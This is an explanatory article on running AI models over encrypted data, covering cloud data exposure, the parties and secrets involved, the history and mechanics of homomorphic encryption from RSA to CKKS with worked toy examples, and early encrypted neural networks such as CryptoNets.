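# Running AI Models on Encrypted Data, and the Limits of Keeping a Model's Internals Hidden

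## Who can see what when a model runs on someone else's computer

Privacy-preserving computation is a group of techniques for processing data on a computer whose owner cannot read that data. Cryptographers first raised the idea in 1978. Much recent work applies it to artificial intelligence, because many AI models run only in data centres and users must send their data there. A hospital, for example, might want a model to summarise a patient's history without showing the record to the company that runs the model. The main technique, fully homomorphic encryption, lets the company compute on the data without decrypting them. Other techniques divide the work among several computers or isolate it inside special hardware.

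### What a model does with a prompt

A modern AI model is a long series of arithmetic operations that use a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and two models with the same layout but different weights behave differently. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, puts the number of weights in the largest models between hundreds of billions and a few trillion.

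Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. Along the way, the computer produces many intermediate values, called activations. For example, if a unit of the model has weights 0.5 and −1 and takes in 2 and 3, it produces 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −2, which becomes an input to later units.

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes the steps. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, and an embedding layer replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of weights and uses an operation called attention to mix into each token's vector some information from other tokens, in proportion to their relevance. The vectors that come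 out of a layer are also activations, and in a language model they are often called hidden states. After the last layer, the computer has a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs.

Since the activations derive from the prompt, a machine that stores them stores traces of the prompt, even if nobody has kept the text.

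### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the right key. NIST's *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)*, a reference page from the US standards agency, describes an ordinary scheme as three algorithms: KeyGen makes the keys, Enc encrypts and Dec decrypts. Decryption must recover the original message, so Dec(Enc(m)) = m for any message m, and the ciphertext alone must reveal nothing meaningful about m. In a symmetric scheme, a single secret key both encrypts and decrypts. In a public-key scheme, KeyGen makes a public key, which only encrypts and which the owner can share with anyone, and a secret key, which decrypts. Whoever has the secret key is the key-holder, and much of the argument over private AI is about who that should be.

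Companies have long encrypted data at rest, meaning data on a disk, and data in transit between machines. Attoresi's *Confidential computing*, a briefing for the EU's data protection supervisor, points out that this leaves data in use exposed, because a processor normally handles it unencrypted. Ordinary ciphertext can't be used for arithmetic, since multiplying it by a model's weight gives a product that decrypts to garbage. So the model's operator, meaning whoever runs the computer it executes on, normally decrypts the prompt first.

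### One prompt's path through a cloud service

When a doctor pastes a patient's history into a chatbot, the browser encrypts the request with TLS, the standard protocol for secure web traffic, so nobody on the network between the browser and the service can read it. That protection often ends at the edge of the service, where a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers, decrypts the traffic. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), which describes a system Apple built to avoid such weak points, warns that a single troubleshooting session on a load balancer may log thousands of users' requests. A company the doctor didn't choose may also decrypt the request. For example, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to its US and European regional addresses.

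The request then reaches the server that runs the model. Software there splits the text into tokens and holds them unencrypted in memory, along with the weights. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of a commercial AI service, the company that supplies the physical machines can ordinarily read anything in that memory. Administrators can also log in to live servers with broad privileges during an outage, and Apple gives the example of one who accidentally copies users' data while trying to back up a server. After the request is finished, OpenAI's prompt caching may keep some activations, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that computed them.

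After the answer goes back to the doctor, the provider often keeps copies of both the prompt and the answer. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models on every cloud platform that offers them, and automated systems screen the stored text for harmful content. Both companies exempt some business customers under arrangements called zero data retention.

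Such an exemption limits storage, but the machines still process the text unencrypted. Anthropic's real-time safety classifiers still run on all traffic, and OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review. Customers also have to take the promise largely on trust. As Apple observes, outside researchers generally cannot verify a provider's claims about what its service does not log.

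### Four parties and four secrets

Four parties have a stake in the doctor's request. The user writes the prompt and wants the answer. The operator runs the computer. Several firms may share this role, with one supplying the machines and another the software that serves the model. The model owner trained or adapted the model and usually wants to keep the weights private. The outside inspector is anyone outside the service with a reason to check it, such as a regulator, auditor or academic.

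The operator and the model's owner are often the same company, but they can be separate. On Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, a developer delivers its model and AWS copies the software into accounts that only AWS can enter. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the developer therefore cannot see logs, prompts or answers. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Bedrock, Anthropic requires that humans be able to review what customers do with the models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS therefore keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them itself, but Anthropic does not receive them. Customers who refuse this arrangement need a special exemption to use the models.

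The secrets at stake are the prompt, the answer, the weights and the identity of the program that ran. In an ordinary cloud service, access to them looks like this:

| Party | Prompt | Answer | Weights | Which program ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows it | Knows it | Hidden, apart from what answers give away | Has only the operator's word |
| Operator | Can read it | Can read it | Can read them | Knows |
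| Model owner | Can read it if also the operator; otherwise depends on the operator | Same as for the prompt | Knows them | Knows if also the operator; otherwise has the operator's word |
| Outside inspector | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Has only the operator's word |

The field exists because of the access shown in the operator's row. The user's entry under weights is qualified because a user can infer something about the weights from enough answers, an attack known as model extraction. Model owners sometimes prefer not to be able to read their own weights. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider keeping the weights sealed from the start of training, so that a thief who gets into the owner's systems finds no readable copy.

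### Confidentiality, correctness and control

Confidentiality concerns who can read a secret, correctness concerns whether the operator did the right computation with the right model, and control concerns who can change, stop or use the model. Any one of these can hold while the others fail, though people often confuse them. 3MI Labs' *COED Technologies*, a 2025 lecture on computing with encrypted data, separates correctness from confidentiality when it describes how a cloud customer has to trust the company both to compute honestly and not to look at the data.

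A provider may not run the model a customer pays for. Someone who pays for Llama 405B, which has 405 billion weights, but gets answers from the 70-billion-weight version has no direct way to tell. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines such substitution and the ways a provider might hide it. The provider could store the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run. It could send only a random share of requests to the substitute, or recognise test questions and use the real model for those. It could also withhold the token probabilities that would help a tester.

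Outside inspectors typically have only the same fixed interface as users and no access to the operator's internal logs, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026). Models with similar designs also behave so much alike that tests based on output alone can miss a careful substitution of one model for another.

Encrypting the prompt does not stop an operator from secretly substituting a smaller model. Homomorphic encryption depends on a property that NIST calls malleability, which means that anyone who has an encryption of m can turn it into a valid encryption of f(m), for a function f of their choosing. The smaller model's output is therefore also a valid ciphertext, and it decrypts normally.

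Similarly, someone can control a service without reading any of the data it handles. Cohere's service runs inside sealed hardware and aims to keep prompts and answers hidden from both Cohere and the cloud provider, but Cohere concedes that whoever operates the infrastructure can still stop or restart it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that cloud companies' staff can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service through administrative interfaces. A provider can also cut off a customer without a key to the customer's data, because it only needs authority over the account. In September 2025, Brad Smith told Microsoft's employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense.

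Control can also be split between companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a June 2026 arrangement in which Apple's AI features run on machines in Google's data centres. Only Apple can approve the software on those machines, and its devices trust only approved software. As the host, Google could presumably still turn the machines off.

Any security claim also depends on an assumption about how the other parties behave. A semi-honest party follows the agreed steps but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. A malicious party may also deviate from those steps, for instance by sending false messages or altering the computation. An operator who runs the advertised model and then searches the logs for information is semi-honest, while one who substitutes a cheaper model is malicious, even if the only motive is to save money. A protocol that is secure against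 semi-honest parties may not be secure against malicious ones.

### Five families of methods

Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, adopt a strict standard of end-to-end privacy, under which only the client can read the prompt and the answer. Users can meet this standard by running the model on their own computer, but they need the weights, which the owner may not release, and a powerful enough machine, as Lim and colleagues note. When the model has to stay on someone else's computer, five families of methods each protect some of the secrets from some of the parties.

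Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) adds a fourth algorithm, Eval, to the usual three, such that Dec(Eval(Enc(m), f)) = f(m) for any computable function f. The user encrypts the prompt and keeps the secret key. The operator runs the model on ciphertext and so can't see the prompt, the activations or the answer, but usually still holds the weights in plaintext. FHE requires a lot of computation, and Lim and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing systems for language models "remain far from practical deployment".

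Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties who distrust one another compute a result together. In a common form, each party splits its input into random-looking shares that reveal nothing separately, and the computers work on those shares. The aim, according to NIST's *PEC tools*, is that no party learns more than it can work out from its own input and output. A user can therefore hide the prompt from the model owner, and the owner can hide the weights from the user, but the computers must exchange a lot of data. In designs with several servers, the protection fails if too many of them pool their shares.

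An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of a computer that the hardware closes off from the machine's owner and operating system. The chip processes the data inside as plaintext, which keeps the method fast. Andreoletti and colleagues therefore consider it the one ready for large-scale use today, and FHE the long-term goal. An enclave can hide the prompt and answer from the operator, and the weights from both the operator and the user. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that gives outsiders evidence of which program is running. The user must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator, and Attoresi warns that enclaves generally give little protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

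A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. An operator could use one to convince a user or an inspector that an answer came from a particular model without showing them the weights. The operator ordinarily produces the proof using the unencrypted prompt, so the operator can still read it.

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that anyone can run it without being able to learn how it works. For an AI model, this would hide the weights even from the person whose computer runs it, though that person could still choose the inputs and read the answers.

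## The search for encryption that can compute, 1978 to 2017

### The loan company's problem

*On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, 1978) describes a hypothetical small loan company that keeps its records on a commercial time-sharing computer, roughly the cloud service of its day. The company doesn't trust the service's programmers, so it stores the records encrypted. It still wants to know the average size of its loans, next month's expected income and how many loans exceed $5,000.

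The company could buy its own computer, or retrieve the records and decrypt them at its office. It could persuade the service to build a processor that decrypts data only inside a secure part of the chip, much like today's enclaves. Or it could find an encryption function that lets the service compute directly on the ciphertexts. The three authors called such a function a privacy homomorphism.

RSA, the public-key scheme that Rivest and Adleman had just invented with Adi Shamir, already had this property for multiplication. In its plain form, RSA encrypts a number x as xᵉ mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Since xᵉ · yᵉ = (xy)ᵉ, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the product of the original numbers. For example, with e = 3 and n = 33, 2 encrypts to 8 and 4 encrypts to 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided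 by 33, and 17 is the encryption of 2 · 4 = 8. But nobody knows how to add two numbers encrypted this way.

Paillier's 1999 scheme lets an operator add encrypted numbers any number of times by multiplying their ciphertexts. An operator who knows a model's weights can therefore compute a weighted sum of encrypted inputs, because multiplying an encrypted number by a known weight of 3 means adding three copies of it. But the operator can't multiply two encrypted numbers together, which attention in a language model requires. In 2005, Boneh, Goh and Nissim published a scheme that allows unlimited additions followed by only one multiplication.

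An encryption scheme that allowed unlimited additions and multiplications could compute anything. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then x AND y is the product xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and these two operations are enough to build any digital circuit. Rivest and colleagues proposed four schemes that could add, some of which could also multiply, but Brickell and Yacobi broke all four in *On Privacy Homomorphisms*. Two could be broken by an attacker who sees only ciphertexts, and the other two by an attacker who also knows some of the messages. Rivest already had doubts about the schemes in 1978. He said "I do not consider any of them very satisfactory" when a colleague raised such attacks in the discussion printed with the original paper.

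The 1978 paper also showed that no encryption scheme can protect the data if the service can add encrypted numbers, encrypt constants such as 1, and see which of two encrypted numbers is larger. The service could double an encrypted 1 to get encrypted versions of 2, 4, 8 and so on, compare each with an encrypted loan, and close in on the exact amount. Modern schemes prevent this attack by keeping the result of each comparison encrypted too. The service can still count the loans over $5,000, but only the loan company can read the count.

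### Why noise gives security

Most modern schemes rest on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone picks a secret list of whole numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, gives an example with four secret numbers in which the first equation is

14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (mod 17).

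The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11). With those values, the left side equals 262, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17, so the published 8 is off by one.

If the equations were exact, about four of them would be enough to find the secret by Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations until one unknown is left. When the equations contain errors, each step combines the errors too, and after enough steps they obscure the answer. The running time of the best algorithms that Regev describes grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

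The slowness of known algorithms is only weak evidence that LWE is hard, since someone may find a faster one. Stronger evidence comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest step between points in a lattice seems very hard in hundreds of dimensions. Regev proved that an efficient way to solve random LWE problems would give an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues, in *Classical hardness of learning with errors*, later proved a version that needs no quantum computer.

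In the variant of the problem that matters more for encryption, an attacker receives pairs (a, b) and has to tell whether b is random or equals a·s plus a small error. Regev showed that this is essentially as hard as finding s. So a·s plus an error looks random to anyone without s, and adding it to a message hides the message.

### A toy example

This example uses a modulus of 1,024, so all arithmetic wraps around at 1,024, and the secret is the number 13. Messages are small whole numbers. Before encrypting, the user multiplies each message by 64, called the scale, which leaves room below the message for the error.

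To encrypt 2, the user picks a random a = 100 and an error of 1, and computes b = 100 × 13 + 64 × 2 + 1 = 1,429, which wraps to 405. The ciphertext is the pair (100, 405). To encrypt 3, the user picks a = 57 and an error of −2, which gives b = 741 + 192 − 2 = 931 and the ciphertext (57, 931).

The operator adds the two pairs and gets (157, 1,336), which wraps to (157, 312). The operator learns nothing about 2, 3 or their sum. The key-holder decrypts by computing b − 13a = 312 − 2,041 = −1,729, which is 319 mod 1,024. Dividing by the scale gives 319/64 ≈ 4.98, which rounds to 5.

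The decrypted 319 is 5 × 64 − 1, where the −1 is the sum of the errors 1 and −2. Errors accumulate with each addition, and the answer stays right only while their total is below half the scale, here 32. With a total error of 33, the key-holder would get 353 instead of 319, and 353/64 ≈ 5.52 would round to 6 with no warning that the answer is wrong.

Without any error, the second ciphertext would be (57, 933). Anyone who knew that it contained 3 could subtract 192 and solve 57s = 741 (mod 1,024), whose only solution is the secret, 13. With an error, the attacker has to try several equations, one for each possible error. That is still easy when the secret is one small number, and an attacker could just try all 1,024 secrets anyway. But real secrets have tens of thousands of parts, and each additional equation multiplies the number of combinations to try.

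The operator can also multiply by a known number. Multiplying (100, 405) by 3 gives (300, 191) after wrapping, which decrypts to 387, or 6 × 64 + 3. Both the message and the error have tripled.

### Why multiplication is harder

Multiplying the two ciphertexts in the example fails because the product of the values they hide is too large for the modulus. Those values are 129 (2 × 64 + 1) and 190 (3 × 64 − 2), and their product is 24,510. This is near 6 × 64² = 24,576, so it encodes the right answer, 6, at a scale of 4,096 instead of 64. But under a modulus of 1,024, it wraps to 958, and the 6 is lost.

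A larger modulus fixes that and leaves another difficulty. The operator can't see 129 and 190, and has to build the product from the a's and b's. Multiplying out the decryption formula gives

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The result has three parts instead of two, and the key-holder needs s² as well as s to decrypt it. Multiplying two such results would give five parts, and the ciphertexts would keep growing.

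The errors also grow much faster. In the example they go from 1 and −2 to −66, because each error is multiplied by the other ciphertext's scaled message. Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* gives a rule of thumb for a related scheme based on whole numbers. If two ciphertexts have errors k₁ and k₂ bits long, their product has an error of about k₁ + k₂ bits. Errors of 10 bits become 20 bits after one multiplication, 40 after a second in sequence and 80 after a third, whereas an addition makes them at most one bit longer. Cryptographers call the accumulated error noise. A scheme that can compute only until the noise gets too large is called somewhat homomorphic, and before 2009 nobody had found a way past that limit.

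### Gentry's bootstrapping

Craig Gentry published the first plausible fully homomorphic encryption scheme in 2009. His definition requires the encrypted result to be no larger, and no slower to decrypt, than a fresh ciphertext, however complicated the function computed. This rules out a trivial solution in which the operator returns the original ciphertexts and specifies which function to apply after decryption.

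The key idea was a way to get rid of noise without the secret key. Decryption removes noise, because rounding throws the error away. The operator can't decrypt, but decryption is itself a computation, which takes a ciphertext and a secret key as inputs. If the scheme can compute on encrypted data, it might be able to run its own decryption procedure on an encrypted key. Gentry called this bootstrapping, and it goes like this:

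1. The user makes two key pairs, encrypts the first secret key under the second public key, and gives the result to the operator.
2. The operator computes on ciphertexts under the first key until their noise is close to the limit.
3. The operator takes a noisy ciphertext and encrypts each of its bits again, under the second public key. The message is now inside two layers of encryption.
4. The operator runs the decryption procedure on the doubly encrypted message and the encrypted first key. This strips the inner layer while the outer one stays in place.
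5. The outcome is an encryption of the same message under the second key. Its noise comes only from step 4, so it doesn't matter how noisy the old ciphertext was, as long as it was still decryptable.

Gentry compares the operator to a jeweller's assistant who works inside a locked box using its built-in gloves, which stiffen after a minute. The assistant then puts the box inside a second one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks the first box there, and continues working with the second box's gloves.

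The trick works only if step 4 leaves room for at least one more addition or multiplication before the noise hits the limit again. Gentry's first scheme couldn't quite do this because decryption involved multiplying two very long numbers. So Gentry added a hint about the secret key to the public key, which let whoever made a ciphertext do most of the decryption work in advance, leaving only a short sum. The hint made the scheme's security depend on a second hardness assumption, that nobody can find which few numbers in a long published list add up to a given total.

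A long computation would need a long chain of keys, each encrypted under the next. To avoid this, schemes normally use one key pair throughout and publish the secret key encrypted under its own public key. Their security then depends on the assumption that publishing this encryption is safe, a property called circular security. Gentry knew of no attack that exploits the published encryption, but circular security is typically hard to prove.

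Every scheme for computing on encrypted data also requires extra work. A program that searches a sorted list normally looks at only a few entries, but under encryption it has to process all of them, because skipping an entry would reveal that it didn't matter to the search. For the same reason, the user has to fix the size of the output in advance.

### BGV, BFV and TFHE

Regev's survey listed fully homomorphic encryption based on LWE as an open problem. Brakerski and Vaikuntanathan solved it in 2011, and much faster schemes followed.

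BGV (2011), from Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan, shrinks the modulus after each multiplication, which also shrinks the noise. The noise then stays roughly level instead of doubling in length each time, so the operator can do a planned number of multiplications without bootstrapping. BFV (2012), from Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren, puts the message in the top digits of the ciphertext, as the toy scheme does, and controls noise without having to change the modulus. Both schemes compute exactly on whole numbers.

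TFHE (2016) takes the opposite approach and makes bootstrapping fast enough to do after every operation. It builds on FHEW (2014), which was the first to bootstrap in under a second. TFHE originally worked on single bits, and later versions can also apply a function of one variable to a small number. It can process many numbers at once only to a limited extent, which is a drawback for a neural network with thousands of activations in every layer.

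These schemes typically use a more compact version of LWE called ring-LWE. In plain LWE, key size grows with the square of the number of unknowns. Ring-LWE replaces the lists of numbers with polynomials such as 5 + 3X − 2X², and multiplies them under the rule that Xᴺ equals −1, where N is a power of two called the ring degree. One polynomial equation then replaces N separate equations, and computers can multiply such polynomials quickly.

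### CKKS: many approximate numbers in one ciphertext

In 2017, Jung Hee Cheon, Andrey Kim, Miran Kim and Yongsoo Song published the scheme now known by their initials, CKKS. Earlier schemes keep the message separate from the noise so that decryption can remove the noise completely. CKKS lets them mix and treats the noise as a rounding error, like the small inaccuracies in computer arithmetic with decimals. Neural networks tolerate such inaccuracies well, and Lim and colleagues call CKKS the main scheme in modern machine learning.

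A CKKS ciphertext holds a whole vector in N/2 places called slots, and arranging data in them is called packing. To encode a vector, the user finds a polynomial whose values at N/2 particular complex numbers are the vector's entries, then multiplies the polynomial by the scale and rounds its coefficients to whole numbers.

With N = 4 there are two slots. At a scale of 64, the vector (3, 2) becomes the polynomial 160 + 23X − 23X³. Evaluating this at the two points and dividing by 64 gives 3.008 and 1.992. The errors come from rounding the coefficients to integers, and would be tiny at a realistic scale of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

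Polynomials are useful here because adding two of them adds their values at every point, and multiplying them multiplies the values. Under the rule X⁴ = −1, the square of the example polynomial is 26,658 + 7,360X − 7,360X³. The scale is now 64² = 4,096, and the slots decode to about 9.05 and 3.97, close to 9 and 4. One multiplication squared both slots, and with a ring degree of 65,536 it would square 32,768 slots.

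Encryption works as in the toy scheme, with polynomials in place of numbers. The secret s is a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. To encrypt an encoded vector m, the user picks a random polynomial a and a small error e, computes b = a·s + m + e modulo a large number Q, and sends the pair (a, b). To decrypt, the user computes b − a·s, which is m + e, and divides by the scale. Adding two ciphertexts means adding their corresponding parts. Multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers, such as weights, means encoding those numbers as a polynomial and multiplying both a and b by that polynomial.

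### Rescaling

Every multiplication squares the scale, so after a few multiplications the numbers would be too large for any practical modulus. CKKS prevents this by dividing each product by the scale, a step called rescaling.

The one-number toy scheme shows this when its modulus is raised to 65,536, which is 64 × 1,024. With the same random choices as before, the encryptions of 2 and 3 are (100, 1,429) and (57, 931). After wrapping, the three parts of their product are 19,679, 43,481 and 5,700, which decrypt to the expected 24,510. The operator divides each part by 64 and rounds it, which gives 307, 679 and 89, and works modulo 1,024 from then on. The new parts decrypt to 307 − 679 × 13 + 89 × 169 = 6,521, which wraps to 377. Dividing by 64 gives about 5.89, which rounds to 6.

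The scale is back to 64 and the product's error has shrunk from −66 to about −1, but rounding has added a new error of about −6. The rounding error is this large because decryption multiplies the rounded parts by 13 and 169. This is one reason real secrets use only −1, 0 and 1.

The modulus has shrunk too, from 65,536 to 1,024, and it can't shrink again without becoming too small to hold the message. In CKKS, the large modulus Q is a product of many primes, each usually close to the scale, and each rescaling removes one. The ciphertext's level is the number of rescalings left.

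### Rotation and key switching

A weighted sum multiplies each input by a weight and then adds up the products. Slotwise arithmetic can do the multiplications, but it can't add products held in different slots. CKKS therefore also provides rotation, which moves every entry of the vector along by a fixed number of places. To add up all the slots, the operator rotates a copy of the vector by one place and adds it to the original, then does the same to the result with a rotation of two places, then four, and so on. Adding up 32,768 slots takes 15 rotations.

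A rotation replaces X with a suitable power of X throughout the ciphertext. In the two-slot example, replacing X with X³ turns 160 + 23X − 23X³ into 160 − 23X + 23X³, which decodes to about (2, 3), so the entries have swapped. But the same replacement applies to the secret s, so the rotated ciphertext decrypts only with a scrambled version of s, much as decrypting the product of two ciphertexts requires s² as well as s.

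Key switching solves both problems. It turns a ciphertext that needs some other secret s′ into one that needs only s. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the public key for this step as an encryption under s of P·s′, where P is an extra number used only for key switching. The operator multiplies the part of the ciphertext that goes with s′ by this key, which replaces s′ with an encrypted copy of it, and then divides by P. The key contains noise, which the multiplication amplifies, and dividing by P removes most of it. *TUTTI* (2026), a paper on faster bootstrapping, describes how implementations keep P small by first cutting the ciphertext into pieces, called digits, and storing a separate part of the key for each digit.

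These public keys are called evaluation keys. The user makes them from the secret key and sends them to the operator. There is usually one for multiplication and one for each rotation distance the program uses. According to Lim and colleagues, multiplying two ciphertexts and rotating a ciphertext take more computation than any other operation except bootstrapping, because both need a key switch.

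### Counting levels

*GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (2026) sets out a full parameter set with a ring degree of 65,536 and a scale of 2⁴². The modulus Q is a product of 32 primes, listed here in the order in which a freshly refreshed ciphertext uses them up:

| Primes | Bits each | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | Bootstrapping: first change of encoding |
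| 7 | 58 | Bootstrapping: removing multiples of the smallest modulus |
| 4 | 34 | Bootstrapping: second change of encoding |
| 16 | 42 | The user's computation |
| 1 | 54 | Base, which must remain for decryption |

The base prime doesn't count as a level, so there are 31. Bootstrapping takes 15, which leaves 16 sequential multiplications for useful work. Any number of multiplications can run in parallel, since they all use the same level.

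Q is 1,492 bits long. A full ciphertext consists of two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and each coefficient is stored as 32 remainders, one per prime. At eight bytes per remainder, this comes to about 34 megabytes for 32,768 packed numbers, or one kilobyte for each. The evaluation keys are larger. This parameter set uses eight digits and four extra primes for P, so one rotation key takes about 300 megabytes.

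Adding more primes would give more levels, but it would also enlarge the modulus, which makes ring-LWE easier to break unless the ring degree grows too, and a larger ring degree slows every operation. Designers therefore try to make bootstrapping use fewer levels. *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026) presents a method that uses fewer levels and works with a ring degree of 32,768, half what the standard method needed for the same security. The design in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) has 13 usable levels between bootstraps at a ring degree of 65,536.

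### When the levels run out

At level zero, the operator can still add but has to bootstrap before multiplying again. Otherwise, the product would be too large for the remaining modulus and would wrap around, like the 24,510 in the toy example, and the key-holder would decrypt nonsense.

CKKS bootstrapping follows Gentry's idea, but its purpose is to get back a large modulus. It starts by treating the ciphertext as if it had been encrypted under the largest modulus. In the toy scheme, the encrypted sum was (157, 312), and the key-holder's subtraction gave −1,729 before wrapping at 1,024 turned it into 319. Under a much larger modulus, nothing wraps, so the ciphertext decrypts to −1,729, which is 319 − 2 × 1,024. The operator now has a large modulus but the wrong message, and must remove a multiple of 1,024 without knowing which multiple it is.

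Additions and multiplications can't do this exactly, so CKKS approximates it with a sine wave. A wave that repeats every 1,024 has the same height at −1,729 as at 319, and close to each multiple of 1,024 it is almost a straight line whose height gives the distance from that multiple. The approximation works only close to a multiple, and 319 is much too far away. According to *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026), implementations typically shrink the message by a factor of 2⁸ to 2¹⁰ first.

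The operator computes the sine as a polynomial, which has degree 127 in the parameter set above. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so reaching 127 takes seven multiplications in sequence, one for each of the seven primes in the table. The operator uses the other eight levels to move the encrypted polynomial's coefficients into slots, where it can apply the sine to all of them at once, and then to move them back.

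Every bootstrap adds some error to the message because the sine is an approximation, whereas Gentry's version cleans the message. In the system with 16 usable levels, the measured precision after a bootstrap was about 17 bits, or roughly five decimal digits. Bootstrapping is by far the slowest operation, so designers of encrypted neural networks plan their programs around it.

### What the operator learns

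The standard definition of security for such schemes is semantic security. An attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one and has to guess which it is. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing time can do more than negligibly better than a coin toss.

Suppose the operator of a language model writes two prompts of the same length, and the user encrypts one of them. Under this definition, the operator can't tell which one it was. Running the model doesn't help, because the operator uses only ciphertexts and keys it already has. The activations and the answer are just as well hidden as the prompt.

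The operator does learn some other things. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) run a language model with eight billion weights under CKKS, and they treat the prompt's length, the encryption parameters and the running time as public. They assume a semi-honest operator and make no claim about a malicious one or about leaks through the hardware's behaviour. As usual with FHE, the operator also has the weights.

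The guarantee depends on ring-LWE. Roughly, the proof shows that anyone who could win the guessing game could also tell ring-LWE pairs from random ones, for the chosen ring degree, modulus, and distributions of the secret and the error. The modulus is P·Q because the evaluation keys use the extra factor P. Those keys are also encryptions of s² and of scrambled versions of s under s itself, so the proof must also assume circular security.

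Designers usually choose parameters for 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ operations. A better attack would lower this estimate. Many implementations use a sparse secret, in which most coefficients are zero, because it reduces the computation needed for bootstrapping. A sparse secret also makes attacks easier, so the other parameters have to compensate.

Ring-LWE has weaker theoretical support than plain LWE because the proofs behind it concern only ideal lattices, which have extra symmetry. Regev knew of no way to exploit this symmetry but left open whether problems on ideal lattices are easier than on lattices in general.

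Semantic security also assumes that the attacker never sees a decrypted result. This matters more for CKKS than for exact schemes, because a decrypted CKKS result still contains some of the noise that protects the secret key, so a key-holder who shares results can reveal the key.

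## The first neural networks on encrypted data, from 2016

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs, and a fixed activation function, which it applies to each sum separately. In image networks this function is most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Homomorphic encryption handles weighted sums well but can't compute ReLU directly, and the early systems differ mainly in how they get around this.

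### Linear layers and activation functions

Since the operator usually knows the weights, a linear layer of any size takes only one multiplication in sequence, or one level in CKKS.

The difficulty is the number of rotations. Suppose a layer turns 1,024 inputs into 128 outputs. For each output, the obvious method takes one slotwise multiplication and then ten rotations to add up the 1,024 products, or 1,280 rotations in all. Halevi and Shoup's diagonal method arranges the weights so that each output's products are already in the same slot. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) turns the vector (5, 6) into (17, 39). The operator multiplies the encrypted (5, 6) by the matrix's diagonal, (1, 4), and gets (5, 24). Then it rotates the encrypted (5, 6) to (6, 5), multiplies that by the other diagonal, (2, 3), and gets (12, 15). The sum of the two results is (17, 39).

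*Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) combined the two methods and needed only 67 rotations for a layer of this size. It took 16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 880 for the obvious method.

Activation functions are harder because additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, so no polynomial can match it exactly. A polynomial can come close to ReLU over a chosen range, but a closer fit or a wider range requires a higher degree, which uses more levels. Outside the range, the polynomial's values soon become very large. A network can't leave out the activation functions, because without them any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one, just as tripling a number and then doubling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

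### CryptoNets

In *CryptoNets*, Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016) replaced the usual activation function with squaring, which takes a single multiplication. They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, where the task is to identify the digit. On encrypted images, the network got 99% of the digits right and made about 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC.

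A user with one image still had to wait about five minutes, as Juvekar and colleagues give CryptoNets' total time as 297.5 seconds, with 372 megabytes of data exchanged. CryptoNets achieved its high hourly rate by packing the same pixel from thousands of different images into each ciphertext, one image per slot. A weighted sum of pixels is then a weighted sum of whole ciphertexts, which needs no rotations. But one image takes as long as a full batch, so the design suits a hospital with thousands of scans better than a doctor with one.

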